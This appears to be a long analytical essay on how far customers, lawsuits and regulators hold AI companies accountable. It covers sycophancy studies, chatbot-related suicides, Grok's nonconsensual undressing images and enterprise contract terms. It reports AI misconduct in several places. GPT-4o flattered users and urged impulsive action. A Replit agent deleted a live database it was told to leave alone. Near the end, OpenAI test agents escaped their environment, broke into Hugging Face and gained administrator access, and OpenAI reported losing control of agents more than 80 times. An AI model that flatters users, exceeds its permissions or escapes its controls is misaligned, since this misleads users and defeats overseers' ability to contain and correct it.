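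The survey also asked about giving up AI alone, while everyone else kept it. The TikTok users who wanted $55 to quit alone would have paid to have everyone quit, and something similar could be true of AI at work. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI for their jobs, and a worker without it may look slow only because her colleagues have it. Some of the $124.50 may therefore be to make up for falling behind, the same problem faced by the accountants whose competitors returned accounts in a day. This effect is probably weaker for AI than for social media, because the most common use, mentioned by 83%, was finding information, and an answer is no less useful if nobody else has a chatbot.

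Giving up AI altogether would have cost the typical user in early 2026 about the price of a cinema ticket. It would have cost the heaviest users more, and theirs are the departures that would hurt the industry most. If the median cost keeps rising as it has, fewer people each year will be able to threaten the whole industry by leaving it.

Users lose far less by leaving one company than by giving up AI altogether. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. People who used several tools did not value AI more than people who used one, perhaps because the tools are so similar. Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers care much more about having AI than about which company supplies it. A user who would not give up AI for $500 might still switch companies for a few dollars, or because she dislikes a contract.

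### Whether there will be rivals to switch to

Switching punishes a company only while other companies offer something about as good. Egan and colleagues expect strong competition for consumers to continue unless the quality of the models diverges. So far the leading companies have matched each other's advances fairly quickly. But customers who switch to get a better model would find it hard to leave a company whose model nobody could match. The Pentagon's interest in Mythos shows how this might happen. The Pentagon had labelled the supplier a security risk, but was prepared to treat it differently when it badly wanted the supplier's product.

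Costs could also reduce the number of rivals. Each question to a chatbot uses computing power, and la diaria puts the cost of keeping ChatGPT available worldwide at about $17 billion a year. Brian LeBlanc, an economist at PNC, told CBS News that AI companies will eventually have to cover their costs and that people are now using these services at their cheapest. If investors lose patience, the weaker companies may merge or close before prices rise. Egan and colleagues studied mainly what consumers want, but demand cannot keep a company in business if it loses money on every subscriber.

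If competition is fierce and consumers regard chatbots as nearly interchangeable, no company can charge much more than its costs. This saves consumers money, but it removes the price premium that gives firms a reason to stay honest in Klein and Leffler's account. Customers may eventually be able to leave AI companies very easily, while the companies have little financial reason to keep them.

Customers also need competitors that behave differently. The people who left ChatGPT in March had Claude as an alternative because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. If it had accepted them, protesters could only have moved between companies with similar contracts, like the circulating customers Hirschman described. Every AI company has now seen that refusing did Anthropic considerable harm, and a smaller company might not survive the same treatment.

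## Chatbot users who wanted something harmful

The people who left ChatGPT in March 2026 knew what they objected to. Other users have liked chatbots for qualities that were bad for them, such as a readiness to agree, and some have used chatbots to humiliate strangers. AI companies closely measure what users like and train their models partly on it, so satisfied users can make a chatbot worse without meaning to.

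### The update that test users liked

Researchers call an AI model sycophantic when it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

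Late in training, a model writes answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI scores them on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added another signal to the score, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

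An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If popularity counts for a tenth of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. OpenAI also compared the reactions of a small number of users who had the update with those of people using the existing version, and those with the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went with the users' approval and released the update.

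On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. User feedback had helped cause the problem, but it also helped expose it when people publicly mocked ChatGPT over the weekend for praising terrible ideas. A thumbs-up, however, records only how someone feels about one answer. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, reproduced in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

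### The subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

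OpenAI restored the model after paying customers complained, a clear example of a company answering to its customers. They were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, and it would be unfair to call all of them victims of flattery, since someone writing a novel may have good reasons to prefer a warmer collaborator. But The Decoder describes the restored model as known for its people-pleasing style, and OpenAI could not restore that warmth for novelists without also restoring it for people who relied on it too much.

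OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day by then. If OpenAI was counting all of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, that was about 900,000 people. Since only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, they may have been as many as one in 40 ChatGPT subscribers. Some of them tried to build their own versions before the retirement, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

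OpenAI says feedback from the protest also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

### Whether people prefer a chatbot that flatters them

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often chatbots side with their users. They collected 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The 11 models they tested, all available by August 2025, sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

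Researchers asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as justified, and half to a version instructed to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, the people who had the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

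The effects on judgment were larger when people read a single reply about a hypothetical conflict. The version Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* included a new experiment in which some people believed a human had written the reply. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. A label telling users they are talking to a machine would therefore probably not protect them.

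Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". So even a customer who wants honest advice, and would pay for it, may choose a flattering chatbot because she believes its advice is honest. Similarly, smokers who wanted safer cigarettes chose filtered ones in the mistaken belief that they were safer.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the other chatbot told people they had behaved badly, so they may have disliked the scolding more than they liked the flattery. Cheng and colleagues also asked people whether they would come back, but did not observe whether they did.

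In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, a neutral one that gave several perspectives, and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, rather than that it gave the best advice.

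Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed their personal lives with a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who had a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the flattering chatbot seems to have changed how people felt about socializing rather than how much they did it.

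Making a chatbot more flattering does not always make people like it more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four different sets of instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to see whether it would stay accurate. The version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60%, and the most flattering version 9%. About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss politics or improve an email. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

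Only about 50 people used each version for each task, so the experiment could have missed small differences. There was also no sign that the accurate version improved people's emails. If the pattern is real, a company gains little by making its chatbot more sycophantic than usual and loses some approval by making it less so. Competition for good ratings would keep chatbots roughly as sycophantic as they are.

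### Whether users notice

People can recognise flattery if someone asks them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to flatter as far more sycophantic than others (by 2.3 standard deviations). Users also complain about flattery unprompted. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one user who found ChatGPT's agreement "really annoying" and could no longer trust its opinion of anything.

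Users are much worse at noticing what flattery does to them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices tried to solve technical problems with a chatbot, and most didn't notice how its sycophancy had affected its answers. One participant who did worse with the flattering version blamed their own irrelevant questions. A customer who blames herself for a product's failure has no reason to complain about the product or stop using it.

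### Two weeks without AI

Even a chatbot that doesn't flatter people might harm them by being so convenient that they stop asking anyone else for help. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had messaged ChatGPT from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

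Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If giving up AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in 100 (p = 0.028). The two-week group also reported seeing people in person more often. Some described asking a relative for a recipe, or a colleague for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group.

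The evidence is only suggestive. Zhao and colleagues tested loneliness and mood as separate hypotheses and found no effect on mood or on wider well-being. A strict correction for testing two hypotheses would double the p-value for loneliness to 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. They recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so they cannot precisely estimate one a third as large.

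About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, which could distort the comparison if lonelier people were more likely to leave one group than the other. An analysis that allowed for this gave similar results. Nearly a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they were not supposed to, which probably made the measured effect smaller. But everyone knew which group they were in, and people who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable.

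Even if the effect is real, no user could have discovered it by herself. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and a woman is lonelier than 50 people in every 100. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would leave her lonelier than 46 of them. A visit from a friend or a bad week at work could easily affect her more than that. She cannot compare the same fortnight with and without ChatGPT, and she would be unlikely to suspect a tool she uses to draft emails.

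Researchers also need many participants to detect such an effect. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,570 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Zhao and colleagues needed fewer because they questioned the same people several times.

A user who knew about the effect might reasonably keep using ChatGPT and accept feeling slightly lonelier in exchange for the time she saved, but she can't make that choice without knowing. People with self-control problems at least know that they use an app too much, and can set themselves a limit. Customers can't hold a company to account for a harm that only an experiment can reveal unless somebody runs the experiment and they hear about it.

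### When a company overrules its users' ratings

OpenAI's conduct in April 2025 is a good reason to doubt Cheng and colleagues' argument that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it keeps people coming back. The company withdrew an update within days, although its test users had liked it. It also promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", meaning even when users in a trial prefer the new version.

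OpenAI had an ethical reason to do this and also a commercial one, the repeat-business motive that Klein and Leffler described. Users who realise that a chatbot praises everything stop relying on it, because its praise is useless. A programmer wants to know whether her code works, and her employer, who may be paying for the chatbot, cares even more.

But the April update was an easy case, because its flattery was crude enough for people to notice within a weekend. Milder sycophancy has lasted longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-mini well after making its promise, yet without special instructions the model still abandoned correct answers much more readily than when Naveed and Fain told it to put accuracy first. OpenAI's record with GPT-4o is also mixed. It brought the model back when many subscribers wanted it, and withdrew it over the remaining subscribers' objections only after nearly everyone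 else had stopped using it.

Concern for long-term trust therefore probably restrains AI companies, but mainly when users will eventually recognise the fault. It protects much less against faults that nobody connects with the product.

### What families' lawsuits changed

A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night looks like a satisfied user in a company's figures. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personalities. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother sued the company and Google that October, and at about the same time Character.AI announced new protections, including a message that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. More families sued, and in November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, their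 main reason for using the service.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death but acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. About five weeks after the family sued, the company introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a child may be in danger. By January 2026 it had also begun estimating, in most of its markets, which users were under 18.

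The effect of the lawsuits is hard to separate from that of other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, so no jury decided whether the product had caused those deaths. But customers' preferences can't explain the changes, because Character.AI took away something its young users wanted, and many were upset to lose it.

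A lawsuit can hold a chatbot company to account because the amount the company may have to pay depends on how badly it has hurt someone, not on how many other users are unhappy. Parents can also sue even if they never paid for the chatbot or knew their child was using it. But the family has to suffer the loss first.

### The people in Grok's pictures

Some users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, wanted to harm other people. Elon Musk controls both xAI and X, the social network where Grok answers posts. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Someone could reply to a woman's picture with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered image publicly, without her consent.

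Researchers cited by Bloomberg put the number of such images at up to 6,700 an hour, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, which covered the week from 25 December. The study found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% appeared to show women and 2% people aged 18 or younger.

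The users who made these images had no complaint about the product, and the people in them could not protect themselves by refusing to use Grok, so pressure had to come from others. Governments acted first. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

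X first responded by limiting image generation to paying users on 9 January, and they kept the feature for the next five days. Having to give payment details may have discouraged some abusers, but the change also gave others a reason to subscribe. Critics accused the company of "monetizing abuse", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and 28 campaign groups urged Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores, as The Express Tribune (2026) reports. X announced the same day that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Neither Apple nor Google had removed the apps by then, though either may have pressed X privately. Advertisers do not seem to have organised a boycott. Many had already left X after Musk bought it in 2022, and X had sued some of them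 for leaving, which may have made others reluctant to speak up. There is also no sign that subscribers cancelled in large numbers.

The new restriction covered subscribers too, but Crowell & Moring note that it applied only where such images were illegal. This strongly suggests that X was responding to the law, because a company worried mainly about its reputation with customers would have had little reason to leave the feature available elsewhere. Reputation may have mattered more to X's competitors. Taylor Wessing observe that OpenAI's and Google's video generators, unlike Grok's, had safeguards against making such images.

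If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment providers to stop dealing with a platform, so the law could force X's customers to leave even if they would rather stay. Ofcom welcomed the restriction in January but continued its investigation. It had not announced a final decision by mid-October, when The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported on its dealings with X. By then, Reuters had found that Grok would still make sexualised pictures of people without their consent.

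## Businesses that build on AI models

A travel agency that puts a chatbot on its website usually rents the AI model behind it from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The agency is the customer, and the travellers are the users. If the chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that she can cancel for free, she will complain to the agency, and she probably doesn't know which company made the model. Business customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue and a good part of OpenAI's. They should be harder to fool than individual subscribers who enjoy being flattered by a chatbot.

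### Why businesses might be stricter customers

A business can run several AI models on the same work and count the mistakes, while a subscriber judges a chatbot only by her own conversations. If a hypothetical retailer uses a model to answer 100,000 questions a month, an error rate of 3% instead of 2% means 1,000 more wrong answers. The retailer could notice that difference, though no single shopper could. A large business may also spend enough that losing it would matter to the supplier, and it can ask for promises in writing.

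A business that builds on an AI model also has to answer to its own customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was. Still, a company that expects to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to choose a good one.

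Expert buyers don't always want more safety, though. Airlines pressed Boeing to avoid requiring simulator training for their pilots, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on its model.

### What business buyers have obtained

AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright. Copyright owners could therefore sue a business that publishes a model's output. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had all offered some protection against such lawsuits, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The protection is usually an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's legal costs and damages. People who use free versions generally don't get one.

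No law required these promises. Businesses could not inspect the training data, so they had good reason to want the AI companies that chose it to carry the risk. The promises may not have cost the AI companies much, since copyright owners were already suing some of them directly.

The promises also have large exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity does not apply if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe someone's rights, or if the customer switched off or ignored the relevant filters. The second exception at least gives customers a reason to leave the filters on. The indemnity also does not cover output that the customer modified or combined with another company's products, which many businesses do routinely.

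Businesses have also obtained better terms on data. In its standard business agreement of May 2025, OpenAI promises not to use a customer's content to improve its services unless the customer agrees, whereas individual ChatGPT users have to opt out. Anthropic may not train its models on business customers' content either, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' contracts.

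Customers have gained less from audits. Once a year, a business can ask OpenAI for a copy of its latest independent audit reports, and Anthropic offers similar ones. Customers have no general right to carry out their own audits. OpenAI's reports cover how well it protects its systems and data, not whether its models give false or dangerous answers. The reports are also confidential, so a customer that finds something alarming in them can't warn other buyers.

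In Klein and Leffler's account, a cheating firm loses every customer because buyers talk freely to each other. OpenAI's agreement makes such talk harder, with clauses that are ordinary in business contracts. Neither side may comment publicly on the relationship without the other's written permission, and disputes go to arbitration, which is usually private. Leaving early can be expensive because a customer must normally still pay any minimum spend it committed to, unless OpenAI seriously breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the breach within 30 days.

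### What the contracts leave out

OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation. Beyond that, it supplies them "as is" and doesn't promise that the output will be accurate or that defects will be corrected. The customer is responsible for checking whether an answer is right and suitable for its purpose.

If OpenAI owes a customer money, the total can't exceed what the customer paid it over the previous 12 months. The main exceptions are gross negligence, deliberate misconduct and the indemnities. Customers usually can't recover lost profits. OpenAI's updated agreement, effective January 2026, keeps the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. ConductAtlas describes a similar 12-month cap in Anthropic's terms, which also rule out claims for lost profits and lost data.

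Suppose an online shop pays OpenAI $200,000 a year for a model that sets its prices, and the model's mistakes cost the shop $3 million in one weekend. Even if the shop can show that OpenAI broke the agreement, it will normally recover at most $200,000, about 7% of its loss. OpenAI's maximum loss doesn't grow with the harm, just as it doesn't when a subscriber leaves.

The customer's own liability can be larger. If someone sues OpenAI over an application that a business built on its model, the business has to indemnify OpenAI, and the cap doesn't apply. OpenAI's current terms also make customers responsible for whatever its AI agents do on their behalf, including purchases. ConductAtlas dates the agent clause to the end of September 2026.

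OpenAI has reasonable grounds for these terms. It can't see how each business uses its model, and a single flaw could affect thousands of customers at once. Unlimited liability might bankrupt the supplier or make the service far more expensive. Software companies were capping their liability long before chatbots existed. Big buyers can sometimes get better terms. A comparison of five AI suppliers on stateofai.pages.dev describes at least one of the caps as negotiable upwards in large deals.

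The business that deploys a model therefore carries most of the risk. In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for writing software, deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. He complained publicly, and within days Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the agent would work on a separate copy of the data. Replit took the blame and fixed the problem, although its agent relied on other companies' models.

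### How competition between firms can pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically analyses a market in which one provider rents an AI model to several competing firms. The AI lowers the firms' costs, but it also causes accidents, such as a travel chatbot giving bad legal advice, which lead to fines or damage the firms' reputations. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm can then make its own version safer, for example by training it on more data, before deciding how much to sell.

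With two firms, the first one's sales are

*q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))*

and its profit is *q₁²* for each unit of market size, before it pays for its own safety work and any flat fee to the provider. Here *c₁* and *c₂* are the two firms' costs of supplying one more unit, including the average cost of accidents. They are measured as fractions of the price at which nobody would buy. The number *γ* shows how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for the other's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the products are identical).

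If *γ* is 0.5 and both firms have a cost of 0.4, each sells 0.9/3.75, or 0.24, and earns 0.24², or 0.0576. The table shows what happens if safer AI lowers a firm's cost to 0.3.

| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a cost of 0.4 | 0.0576 | 0.0576 | 0.1152 |
| Only the first cuts its cost to 0.3 | 0.0860 | 0.0514 | 0.1374 |
| Both cut their costs to 0.3 | 0.0784 | 0.0784 | 0.1568 |

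When only the first firm cuts its cost, it gains 0.0284 and its rival loses 0.0062. The industry gains only 0.0222, because part of the first firm's gain comes from taking its rival's customers.

Suppose the safety work costs each firm 0.025. The first firm does it because the gain, 0.0284, is more than the cost. Its rival then does the same, because it gains 0.0270. Each ends up with 0.0784 minus 0.025, or 0.0534, which is less than it started with. They are in the same position as Ann and Ben with their heavy cars, except that this race helps other people, because the price falls from 0.64 to 0.58 and there are fewer accidents.

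Tsoy shows that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. They can spend too much even when customers' gains from lower prices are counted, but only if there are enough close competitors (at least eight when *γ* is 0.5). With more competitors, each firm also sells less, so it has less reason to invest. Competition can therefore push firms to invest in safety, as optimists about customers hope, but adding competitors doesn't always produce more safety.

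### Why the provider may spend too little

When the provider makes its model safer, every firm that uses it benefits. But the provider pays for the safety work before it negotiates its fees, and it then collects only part of what each firm gains. If ten firms would each gain $1 million from a safer model and the provider can secure 30% of each gain, it collects $3 million. It won't do safety work that costs $5 million, even though the firms would gain $10 million in total. The firms could pool their money to pay for the work, but each negotiates alone.

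Tsoy concludes only that the provider *may* underinvest, because each firm will pay extra for safety that gives it an edge over its competitors, and some of that money reaches the provider.

In an extension with several rival providers, Tsoy finds that competition lowers the fees firms pay but doesn't change safety spending. A firm that can threaten to switch gets a discount, but the size of the discount doesn't depend on how much its current provider spends on safety. This result assumes that each firm has already paired up with a provider, so providers can't win new customers by being safer, which is how competition would most plausibly reward safety.

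Making the AI provider liable for accidents might not help. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability to the provider from the firms that build on its model, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's safety spending changes. Adding new liability is more likely to work, provided that safety work can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes AI less profitable, which gives everyone less reason to invest.

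Both results assume that the firms know how safe the provider's model is when they negotiate. A business that receives one confidential security audit a year knows much less. If it can't tell a safe model from a risky one, it has no reason to pay more for the safe one, and the provider loses even the partial reward that Tsoy describes.

### What a minimum standard would do

A regulator could require every firm's finished system to reach a certain level of safety. This changes nothing if the firms would have reached that level anyway. Otherwise, they do more safety work, and the provider does at least as much as before. The regulator could instead set a safety standard for the provider's model. The firms might then do less safety work, since they start with a safer model, but their finished systems would never end up less safe.

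A moderate safety standard for the provider can even make the industry richer. When the firms also do their own safety work, the provider does less than would be best for the industry, and a rule can correct this but separate negotiations do not. If the standard is too strict, firms could stop using AI, or the provider could go out of business. Tsoy also assumes that the regulator can detect every violation and impose large enough fines. An earlier analysis by Laufer and colleagues found that a weak standard could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of competition and safety costs.

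Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and covers faults such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer as companies train their models on more safety data. In this analysis, harm to bystanders affects anyone's decisions only if a fine or a scandal makes it cost a firm money.

### What it costs a firm to refuse AI

The figures in the table also apply if the saving comes from adopting AI at all. Suppose one of the two firms refuses to adopt it while the other cuts its cost from 0.4 to 0.3. The first firm's profit falls from 0.0576 to 0.0514, or 11%, although nothing in its own business has changed. If it also has to pay 0.055 in rent, it goes from a small profit to a loss, like the farmer on Cochrane's treadmill.

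The rival's adoption of AI makes the firm that refuses it poorer, and slightly reduces the profit that firm would gain by adopting, from 0.0284 to 0.0270. The pressure to adopt comes mainly from the danger of going out of business. Like the accountants whose competitors adopted AI, such a firm can't credibly threaten to give it up.

The size of the savings is much less certain. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets software developers do, one participant described finishing a year's project in two months. Another said a 90-page document took two days instead of two weeks. These are people's own impressions, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

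*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites that trial among several with conflicting results. Controlled experiments on isolated programming tasks found that AI made people 21% to 56% faster, while a study in the public sector found no significant change. Many of these studies tested tools that are now out of date. Even so, He and colleagues observe that executives have been imposing AI on their staff based on promises much larger than the evidence supports. Some of those executives may be optimistic, but a manager who is unsure whether AI works may also find it safer to adopt it with everyone else than to be the only one who doesn't.

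### Employees who are told to use it

Shopify, which runs software for online shops, has told employees that using AI well is a basic expectation of the job. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt its AI tools. Employees at either company can complain about a tool, but they can't stop using it without risking their jobs.

He and colleagues studied a milder case in detail. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a colleague normally checks before the company accepts them. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

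The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's share of this increase, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes among colleagues over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about half at the level of use developers had reached by April. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Other firms would probably gain less, since this company placed no limit on spending.

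It is unclear how much choice the developers had about using AI. Of the 564 who were active for at least three months, 113 never used the company's two main AI tools, but the records begin 17 months before the order, so some of the 113 may have left before it came. Any who stayed had to meet the same target as colleagues who used AI.

Developers also could not avoid AI by declining to use it themselves, because somebody had to check the code it wrote. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they covered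 rose from about 19% to 84%.

This counts against the idea that businesses keep AI companies honest by testing what they buy. This software company had technical expertise and plenty of money, yet its staff checked the AI's work less closely as they came to depend on it more. Quality may not have suffered, since developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. But He and colleagues point out that these measures would miss many defects and breakdowns. The company's own customers, who use its software for customer support, would have been even less likely to notice that fewer people were checking the code.

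The employer's spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. To the supplier, this would have looked like a very happy customer, though it couldn't tell from the bill which developers loved the tool and which were trying to hit a target. The employer could still leave a supplier. It had started with Cursor, a rival programming tool, and dropped it in February 2026, after most of its developers' AI use had moved to Claude Code.

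## Risks from AI models that no customer has bought

The software company was able to drop Cursor because it was a customer, but nobody had bought the main AI model behind the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents when they escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI never intended to release the main model, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The second model in the test was apparently already public, since CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two as unreleased.

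Hugging Face was a bystander, and it could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription because nobody could subscribe to the model. OpenAI's paying customers could have left on Hugging Face's behalf, but the attack did them no obvious harm.

### What OpenAI did after the attack

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked the company to publish a full record of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Delangue was using what Hirschman calls voice (complaining to an organisation) without the threat of exit (leaving it).

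In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It also published a report in which it called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that it should have noticed the agents' behaviour sooner. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had seen models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the test continue. Customers had no way of knowing this in May, so they could not have objected.

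On 20 September another research model, which was supposed to be working offline, contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

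By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). It was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for other cases. The attack on Hugging Face was the most severe case it had found.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

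Bonta also says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed attacks.

OpenAI ordered the pauses itself, apparently without customers asking for them. It had other reasons to act, since it could expect investigations and lawsuits and hoped to list on the stock market. It was also in some danger from its own agents, which Bonta alleges had gained administrator access to critical parts of its systems. A developer that cannot control its models has a selfish reason to slow down, whether or not its customers care.

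### Revenue before and after the attack

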